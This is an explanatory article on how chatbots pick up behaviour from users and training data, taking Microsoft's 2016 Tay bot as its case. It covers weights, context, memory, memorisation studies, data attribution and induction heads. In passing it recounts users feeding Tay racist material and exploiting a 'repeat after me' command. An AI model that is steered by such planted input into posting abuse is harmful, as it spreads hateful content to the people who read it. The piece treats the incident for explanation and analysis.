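# Deep learning as an explanation of how AI systems pick up behaviour from their inputs, and the case of Microsoft's Tay

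## What does it mean to say that a chatbot learned its behaviour from its users?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it posted a series of racist and sexist messages. The usual explanation is that Tay learned from the wrong people. Ingram (2016), writing in *Fortune* the day after the launch, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". According to the BBC's report *Tay*, Microsoft had designed the bot to learn from its conversations, and some users decided to feed it racist material.

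Microsoft had encouraged this reading. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted the company's promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft's first statement about the trouble, which Ingram reported, also described Tay as learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But people use "learn" for several things a computer can do with a user's words, and these differ in how long the effect lasts, who else sees it and what would have prevented it.

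### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, which pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. According to GeekWire's glossary of AI, a leading model in 2026 has hundreds of billions of weights, the biggest have trillions, and nobody can say what any single weight does.

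Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network attempts an example, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the first and largest stage of training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts. Deep learning is this procedure applied to a network of many layers. The survey contrasts it with ordinary software engineering, in which a programmer writes the instructions by hand. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The survey's example is a general model trained further on radiological images.

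Once a chatbot is in service, its weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. One reason for keeping them fixed is commercial. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and outside sign-offs, all of which apply to one specific set of weights. If the weights change, those records no longer describe the current product. Transformer gives a second reason, which recalls the case of Tay. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily make the model racist.

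Some systems do update while people are using them. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* defines online learning as updating a model slightly with each new observation, without waiting for a separate retraining run. If the common account of Tay is literally true, Tay worked this way.

The last term is context, the text a model receives when it answers. In the glossary of Harvard's Belfer Center, context includes the user's message, any additional instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has fetched. If a chatbot uses your name ten minutes after you gave it, that is usually because the earlier conversation, including your name, was sent to it again with your latest message.

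A model is also different from the system around it. In the survey's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. That other software can repeat a user's words without using a model at all.

### Four routes from a user's words to a chatbot's output

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Mondays are a hoax, and the chatbot later posts the same thing. This could have happened in at least four ways.

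Saying that a chatbot learned a behaviour from its users can mean that its weights changed. The company collects users' messages or reactions and trains the model on them, and the new weights make the behaviour more likely. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, does this unusually fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns the users' reactions into scores, recalculates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. Each cycle is a separate training run followed by a test, so it falls short of online learning in the strict sense. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, a 2026 comparison of ways to give models a long memory, reports that production assistants overwhelmingly adapt to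 individual users through text supplied as context and leave the weights frozen.

The chatbot may have picked up the sentence from **the context of the current conversation**. The user may have asked for it ("end every message by saying that Mondays are a hoax") or may have said it so often that the model continues the pattern. Transformer credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with first demonstrating, in 2020, that a large language model can pick up a task from text alone, with no fine-tuning. The effect disappears when the user opens a new conversation.

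**The software may store the user's words in a database and retrieve them later** when they seem relevant. A simple chatbot might post the saved words unchanged. A present-day assistant adds them to the context that the network uses to write its reply. ChatGPT's memory works in this second way. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected email among the sources ChatGPT can use. A separate setting determines whether OpenAI may also train its models on a personal account's chats.

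This route can have a large effect by itself. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights on 97 tasks, repeating each task several times. Without memory, the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 17.0% when the system wrote a verified rule into memory after a failure and retrieved it on later trials. The two versions were statistically indistinguishable on the first trial, when the memory was still empty, as one would expect if the notes caused the improvement. Mistral Large's success rate was higher still, at 28.9%, when it read notes built up by a different model, Claude Sonnet 5. An observer would say that the agent had learned, even though its weights had not changed.

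A chatbot can repeat its users' words without a neural network if a programmer writes a rule telling it to post whatever follows "repeat after me". Tay responded to a command of this kind, but nobody outside Microsoft knows whether an engineer wrote the rule or the behaviour arose in some other way. In a screenshot that shows only the bot's reply, the repeated text looks just like the bot's own opinion.

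These routes are not perfectly distinct. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, adds a small memory module to a fixed main network. The module's own weights change in real time, so a weight change does the job of a notebook. One message can also take several routes in turn. For example, an echo command produces a post, the system stores it, and months later somebody trains a model on the stored posts.

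### What each route predicts

A company's engineers could check the logs to see which route a message took. Everyone else has to infer the route from the chatbot's behaviour, which differs from one route to another.

| Route | Does the effect outlast the conversation? | Does it reach other users? | Does it extend to new wordings? | Does it need a retraining run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | Yes, until later training overwrites it | Yes, everyone who uses the same weights | Often, and more so after varied examples | Yes, or constant small updates under online learning |
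| Context | No | Only people in the same conversation | Yes, while the text stays in the context | No |
| Stored text | Yes, until someone deletes it | Only if users share the store | Yes if a model reads the text first; hardly at all if the system posts it word for word | No |
| Hand-written rule | No: the rule remains, the user's text does not | Anyone can trigger the rule, but each gets back only their own text | No | No |

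A change in the weights is durable but not permanent, because training on new material can erase it, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Information kept as text can also be lost if the system repeatedly summarises it to save space. In a test of coding assistants, *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% when the same knowledge was stored in the weights.

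Whether a chatbot can reword an insult is weaker evidence of how it acquired the insult than it seems. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family on twenty facts, one after another, and tested them with questions they had not seen in training. Varied training examples helped the models use a fact to answer such questions more than strict repetition did, and the models could recite a newly stored fact more easily than they could use it. So a bot trained on thousands of near-identical insults might well repeat the insult without doing much else with it, and an outsider could mistake this for the output of an echo command. An outsider could also wrongly conclude that a bot had been trained on an insult, because a model can freely rephrase an insult that appears only in its context.

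The reach and speed columns together probably provide the most useful evidence. If a chatbot repeats a message's content within minutes to a stranger who never saw the message, the context of a single conversation, an echo command or an ordinary retraining run cannot explain it. That leaves online learning or a store that all users share. Speed is weaker evidence over longer periods. Cursor's five-hour cycle would fit three times into Tay's 16 hours, though Cursor's system is about ten years newer.

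How long a behaviour persists may also become a weaker sign of whether the model's weights have changed. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out the view that a model able to hold six months of work in its context might never need its weights updated from use. A behaviour could then last half a year and still come from context alone. For now, using context and updating weights are not interchangeable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that compressing the context made models more efficient without much improving their ability to learn new tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good outputs, adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

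### The standard for a causal claim

The claim that users caused a particular tweet is true only if the tweet would not have appeared without what those users wrote. Philosophers call this a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had things been different. The ideal test is to run the same system twice, with and without the users' messages, and keep everything else the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a system's inner workings, its training data and what it would have decided under different circumstances among the things one has to know for its output to count as transparent.

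OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, compares two replies to a user who asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist. With memory, it names the user's model of Sony camera and its housing, which the question didn't mention. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, so it doesn't show how often memory helps, but comparing replies to the same question with and without memory is the right kind of comparison.

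Applying the standard to a chatbot requires specifying which input is in doubt. Every reply depends on the question before it, so if a leading question draws an ugly answer, deleting the question also removes the answer, which doesn't show whether the bot was taught to give it. To show that trolls taught the bot, one would delete their earlier messages and keep the question. Because chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, a single rerun that comes out differently proves little. A fair test compares how often the output appears with and without the trolls' messages.

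The case is harder when either of two causes would have been sufficient. If an offensive phrase was already in the text from which a company built its bot, and trolls then sent the same phrase, the bot might still say it if only one source were removed. By the simple test, neither source would then count as a cause, which cannot be right. One has to remove both together or ask how much each added to the chance that the bot would say the phrase.

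Users can pass the test without being the only cause. The Future of Life Institute (2016) observed that people tended to blame the trolls for trolling rather than the designers for failing to make Tay troll-proof. If a working filter would have stopped a tweet, the missing filter passes the test too.

The claim may also concern either one output or a whole pattern of behaviour, and the difference matters. Jackson and colleagues report that when Cursor compared versions of Composer on live users, code from the improved version stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. This is decent evidence that training on users' reactions changed the model's overall behaviour, but it doesn't show whose reaction led to a given line of code.

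### Why "it uses deep learning" does not explain a tweet

Deep learning is a way of arriving at a set of weights. If a chatbot's replies come from a network trained this way, both its polite and its hateful replies do, so the use of deep learning cannot explain why one particular reply was hateful. Nor does it show which row of the table applies. The same trained network could have learned a phrase in fine-tuning or received it from the conversation or a database, and an echo command could have bypassed the network altogether. To explain the tweet, we have to identify which text was responsible, how it reached the bot, and what the bot would have posted without it.

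Loose use of "learn" hides the difference between changing a model's weights and other ways that input can affect its output. Transformer uses the word only for changes in the weights. OpenAI writes that its memory system lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", but the system it describes prepares text for later use as context. DW's *A racist machine* (2016) described Tay as "parroting" offensive comments, then cited Microsoft's account that the bot was supposed to learn to sound like a real person from users' tweets. A command that made Tay repeat users' words would explain the parroting without any learning.

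Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubted that the word "learned" suited Tay at all. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, he described the bot as "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". He was judging from outside, since Microsoft had not published the design. He also hoped that Tay would return and explain the source of every tweet, which would apply the counterfactual standard to each output. Chatbot makers still do not offer that much. ChatGPT can now list past chats and files that contributed to a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Microsoft never released Tay's logs, so nobody outside the company can run the comparison on Tay.

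## How does training put a pattern from data into a neural network?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind present-day chatbots, spends the first and largest stage of its training learning to predict the next word in a text. (Real models work with tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) Training reduces the error, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the word that actually came next.

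### One prediction and one update

Suppose the text so far is "I can't stand" and only three words could follow: "Mondays", "queues" and "jazz". The network passes the text through its layers and produces a score for each word. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

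probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

If all three scores are 0, each word gets a probability of one third.

In the training text the next word is "Mondays". The program measures how bad the prediction was, usually with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. Here the loss is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. It would be 0 if the network had given "Mondays" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. As the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* points out, the probabilities have to add up to one, so making the correct answer more likely makes the wrong ones less likely.

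The program then computes the gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if each score went up slightly. For softmax followed by cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is simply the predicted probability minus the true value, where the true value is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the scores. With a step size of 1, the update looks like this:

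| | "Mondays" (correct) | "queues" | "jazz" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Score after | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Probability after | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The loss falls from 1.10 to about 0.55. If the same example came up again, a second update would raise the probability of "Mondays" to about 0.72, a smaller gain than the first because the error was already smaller.

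This example is simplified, because a real network computes its scores from its weights and the scores can't be edited directly. The program has to work backwards through the layers, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and change the weights. In a network with a single layer, the gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. *Logistic Regression* gives the example of a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The first review is positive and contains three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at 0, so the program gives the review a 0.5 chance of being positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises to 0.15, and the weight for negative words also rises, to 0.10.

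That second change is wrong, because negative words are not a sign of a positive review. They were present when the error occurred, so their weight got a share of the correction. According to the chapter, later reviews full of negative words should push the weight back down. A single example therefore changes the weights crudely, and a reliable pattern appears only after many examples have pushed them in a consistent direction. Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples before each update, which makes the steps less erratic.

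### How frequency in the data becomes probability in the output

Most contexts don't have one correct continuation. Say "Mondays" follows "I can't stand" in 70% of cases in the training text and something else follows in the other 30%. If the model gives "Mondays" a probability q, its average loss on this context is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.69 if q is too low at 0.5, and to 0.76 if q is too high at 0.9. The updates also settle at q = 0.7. Each time "Mondays" comes up, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − q, and each time something else comes up, training lowers its score in proportion to q. At q = 0.7, the average upward push (0.7 × 0.3) and the average downward push (0.3 × 0.7) cancel out.

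The same holds for any number of words and any frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the general rule that minimising cross-entropy matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training data. When a chatbot writes, it typically draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So a continuation that made up 70% of the data should turn up in about 70% of the outputs. If the designers make the chatbot always choose the most likely word, the 70% becomes 100%.

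The loss does not measure whether a sentence is true or decent. If most replies to a certain kind of message in the training text are abusive, the model with the lowest loss makes abusive replies likely in that context. In this sense, deep learning does put other people's behaviour into a system, but it is the behaviour of the people who wrote the training text, who may not be the chatbot's users.

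Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how closely real models follow these frequencies. He used Pythia, a family of models with public training text and 70 million to 12 billion weights, and counted what followed a given string everywhere in that text. For 20% of the strings he sampled, the model's probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly. This isn't an estimate for text in general, because he deliberately included many strings that occur often. The agreement generally improved with larger models and more training.

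The model's probabilities were closest to the counts for strings with practically only one continuation, such as bits of computer code and web-page templates, some of which occur millions of times. Two groups of strings had the worst matches. Those in the first group occur only once or twice. For example, the words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appear once in the data, so based on the count, their single continuation has a probability of 1, but the 12-billion-weight model spread its probability over many words. That is arguably the better prediction, because many things could follow. The strings in the second group each occurred more than 10,000 times with a wide variety of continuations, and their poor match is harder to explain. Among these frequent strings, the match tended to be worse when the continuations were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest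 model). Longer strings had better matches than shorter ones.

So the 70% rule describes the target of training, which real models reach in some contexts and miss in others. Izzo also looked only at models with no training beyond next-word prediction. Commercial chatbots are trained further on conversations and ratings, which changes the probabilities again.

### Why a pattern reaches sentences that were never in the data

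A program could match the frequencies perfectly by storing a table of every string and what followed it, but the table would be too large and have too many empty rows. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, calculated that a full description of all ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need about 10^50 numbers. Almost any sentence a user types will be new, so the table would have no entry for it. Language models of the time handled new sentences by combining very short stored sequences, typically three words long.

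Bengio and colleagues gave each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers and trained these lists together with the rest of the network. Words that appear in similar surroundings receive similar updates and end up with similar lists. The network computes its probabilities as a smooth function of the lists, so a small change in the lists changes the probabilities only slightly. In the paper's example, if the lists for "cat" and "dog" are close, and so are those for "bedroom" and "room", an update that makes "The cat is walking in the bedroom" more likely also makes "A dog was running in a room" more likely. One training sentence thus raises the probability of many similar sentences that are not in the training data.

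The updates can spread like this because all sentences share the same weights. When the program changes a weight to improve one prediction, it also changes every other prediction that uses that weight. In a table, by contrast, correcting one row leaves the others unchanged. Training a chatbot on helpful answers about one subject can therefore improve its answers about another, and training it on an insult aimed at one group can presumably make the same insult more likely for a group with a similar position in the data. Some side effects of training don't resemble the training text at all.

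Studies of grammar give mixed evidence that the spreading is real. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual English construction ("a beautiful five days") from the training text and found that models could still handle it, because related constructions remained. However, Oba and colleagues inserted made-up words into training text and found that models learned from direct examples of a grammatical pattern but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

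### When a model memorises instead

The same procedure can also store individual examples without extracting any pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing each picture's correct label with one drawn at random. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and there was nothing to learn except which label went with which picture.

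A version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training pictures, but only 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing among ten categories would give. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures but scored about 86% on new ones, or 89% with some standard techniques. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues did not have to change any settings to get these results, and training took only moderately longer than with the correct labels.

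Perfect performance on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a network has picked up a general pattern. A network's size also can't explain why it generalises when it does, because networks large enough to memorise all their training data often generalise well. Philosophers and theorists are still working out why, a problem that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the generalisation puzzle. For explaining a chatbot, the useful part of the result is that the data made the difference. The network and the training method were the same in both conditions, and only the labels changed.

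#### Repetition and size

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) published the classic measurements of memorization in language models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave models from the open GPT-Neo family the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words in this data, so a match by luck is unlikely.

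Larger models reproduced passages exactly more often, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Models also reproduced passages that occurred many times in the training data far more often than those that occurred only a few times. Longer openings helped too, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. A model can therefore contain a passage that nobody discovers because nobody has typed enough of its beginning.

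To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, a similar family of models trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The comparison comes close to the counterfactual standard for causal claims, because GPT-2's completions show roughly what a model would have written without that training text. The 40% figure doesn't apply to the training data as a whole, because the sample contained a far higher share of repeated passages. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-weight model had memorised at least 1% of ordinary training text.

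Later work has confirmed that larger models memorise more, and has found much larger cases of memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained 1-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 under the same conditions and found less word-for-word memorisation in the smaller one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which also counts passages with a few altered characters or words, found much more memorisation in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 than in its smaller versions. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few others. Most of the 14 models tested showed almost no memorisation of other books.

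Exact repetition may matter less than the older results suggested. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model research, describes evidence that models can piece together a passage from several partly overlapping versions. So a slogan that hundreds of people post with small variations could still end up in the weights of a model trained on their posts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models need fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, and that large models can do so after just one. Training a model to memorise random sequences also made it faster at memorising new ones. These results concern transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, the year after Tay's release.

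#### How much fits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a model's total capacity. They first had to separate memorisation from generalisation, because a model can produce a training sentence without having stored it. In their example, a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" might have memorised the answer or done the multiplication. Under their compression-based definition, a model has memorised a text to the extent that the text takes fewer bits to write down with the model's help than with the help of a reference model that captures only the general patterns.

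Morris and colleagues then trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. They also mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, around one two-thousandth of the text. This estimate is rough and extrapolates a long way, as the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million weights.

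The figure also depends on how it is measured. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on a task with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which is the more dependable result.

With real text, models first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they began to do better on text they hadn't seen. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that this happens because a model that can't store every example separately has to reuse information across several of them, and information that serves several examples is a general pattern. When trained on enough carefully deduplicated data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages from outside the training set, so all their remaining successes came from generalisation.

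A model can still memorise whole books, probably because a famous book appears online in many copies and quotations, whereas Morris and colleagues made sure that each passage appeared only once. A model trained on a huge dataset stores very little that is specific to the average sentence, but it can store a sentence word for word if that sentence occurs thousands of times. So a model's ability to produce an offensive sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data, unless the sentence is long and peculiar enough that no general pattern would produce it.

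### Tracing an output back to its training data

Researchers have three main ways to find out which training text led to an output. These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need, and the one that needs the least measures something different from the one that needs the most.

#### Retraining without the data

The most direct way to test whether some text caused a behaviour is to remove the text, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Doing this for one example at a time, known as leave-one-out retraining, is usually impractical because every example requires a complete training run, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). However, researchers can remove a whole category of text at once.

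Sindlinger and colleagues did this for words such as "anymore", which in standard English normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens of text and another on the same text without the sentences that show this pattern. Given pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, the first model preferred the correct one in 86% of cases and the second in 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the first model learned the rule from the sentences removed from the second model's training text.

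Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers tested facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and deleted every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one of them. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model got 261 facts wrong that it had previously got right, but it also got some others right for the first time. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, so the model could answer correctly.

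Retraining has several drawbacks. The filter may miss relevant sentences, which Sindlinger and colleagues suspect happened with one of their grammatical patterns. The remaining text alone may be enough to produce the behaviour. Two training runs on identical data also differ somewhat, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so a small difference between two models may be noise. Above all, retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to check its results about grammar, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for nearly eight months.

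A variant that needs less computation starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model. *Rewriting History* (2025) alters the relevant documents in the next batch of training data, continues training from the saved copy and measures how the behaviour changes. This still tests cause and effect, but it covers only one stretch of training and doesn't remove what the model had already learned.

#### Influence functions

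Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017. It builds on the gradient from the worked example. Every training sentence pushes the weights in some direction, and one can calculate which direction would have made a given output more likely. If the two directions agree, the sentence probably contributed to the output. In symbols, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is

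influence(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g(z) and g(z′) are the gradients of the loss on each text, and H describes how the loss curves around the final weights. The simplest version leaves out H and just measures how similar the two gradients are. More elaborate versions approximate H, which is far too large to compute exactly for a language model.

The formula assumes that training has brought the loss to a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked whether the method finds the right sentences in cases where retraining had already shown which sentences mattered. For each output, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For one grammatical pattern ("There are few cars" against "There are all cars"), up to 86% of these sentences showed the pattern. For "himself" and "herself", the best result was 30%.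 BM25, a keyword-ranking formula used in search engines, scored 100% on that pattern but did worse than influence functions on most of the others.

Many of the supposed misses were still relevant in some way. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but plausibly helps a model with "The boy hurt himself". Results were worse for facts. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These tests used small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

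Other researchers doubt the method for similar reasons. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the examples or gave them more weight. An influence score is best treated as a lead to be checked. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the method can identify the wrong data and result in "unwarranted blame".

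#### Searching for the same words

The fastest method doesn't use the model's weights. OLMoTrace, built at the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its output. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose public training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system keeps a sorted index of the text, finds the longest stretches of the output that appear in it, discards the common ones and shows documents that contain the rest. Tracing a typical answer takes about four and a half seconds.

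In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the line "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the line in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret a matching document as a cause of the output. The model might have produced such a common sentence without that document. It might also have copied the words from the user's message, which requires no change to its weights.

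If a search finds a long phrase nowhere in the complete training data, the model can't have memorised the whole phrase, although it may have assembled it from similar ones. Small changes can make the search miss a copied passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it usually ranked the true source much lower than a competing system did. Each changed name had broken the match into short pieces that many unrelated documents share.

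If a chatbot posts something offensive, a text search could establish whether the phrase was in its training data, and influence functions could suggest which other texts to examine. Only retraining the bot without those texts could show that it would have behaved differently. All three methods need access to the training data, and the last two also need the model or the means to rebuild it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could try several methods and present the one that supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame users for its bot's output could do this, and outsiders without the data could not check.

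## Can a chatbot copy its user without any change to its weights?

A chatbot can copy its user without any change to its weights, because a trained model can repeat text it has never met before if that text is in its context. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1 billion weights a random sequence of 25 tokens, then the same sequence with the last token missing, and checked whether the model predicted that token. A quarter of the way through ordinary training, the model got it right 93.7% of the time. A random sequence of that length almost certainly occurs nowhere in the training text, so the weights can't have held the answer.

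Researchers call this ability in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's ability to acquire and apply new associations from its context alone, without updates to its weights.

### How an induction head copies

Inside a transformer, every word in the context has its own list of numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. Components called attention heads move information from one word's list to another's. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes how two attention heads can work together to continue a repeated sequence. In the paper's example, the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

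1. A head in an early layer adds to each word's list a record of the word before it. The list for "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The network has to predict what follows the second "cat". A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares "cat" with these records and finds a match at "sat".
3. The induction head raises the score of "sat" as the next word.
4. The model writes "sat", which becomes part of the context. The same steps now lead from "sat" to "on", and so on through the sentence.

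Suppose that "sat", "slept" and "ran" would otherwise each have a score of 0, and so a probability of one third. If the induction head adds 2 to the score of "sat", softmax gives it a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 2), or about 79%. A training update can produce a similar jump by changing the weights, and that change lasts. Here the jump depends on the first sentence. If that sentence were "The cat sneezed on the mat", the same weights would raise the score of "sneezed" instead.

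This method can fail a few words later. After "The cat sat on the", the context contains two possible continuations of "the", "cat" and "mat", so matching only the current word doesn't determine which is right. Matching the last two words resolves this, because "on the" has occurred only once before, followed by "mat". Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for heads that match several recent words. In larger models, the mechanism is more complex than this two-head circuit, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

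### How much of in-context learning this explains

Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period.

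The models' mistakes also fitted the theory. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the jump made them better at predicting the end of "the Dursleys", which occurs several times. It made them worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The matching timing could have another cause, so the researchers also experimented on the models directly. One-layer models, which can't run one head after another, showed no jump. The jump appeared after a small design change that let a single layer form induction heads. In small models made up only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

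Later experiments support a role for induction heads in copying and pattern completion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in models that were predicting made-up sequences. In models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, predictions fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of using the sequence. Other parts of a model also contribute to copying. In the smallest model for which *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives figures, removing the strongest induction head hurt copying less than removing the block of ordinary units in the same layer.

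The claim about in-context learning as a whole has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and a new question. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads left performance about the same as removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Induction heads do matter for the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens, but that gap is a poor measure of whether a model can pick up a task from examples. The two kinds of head are also related, as many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

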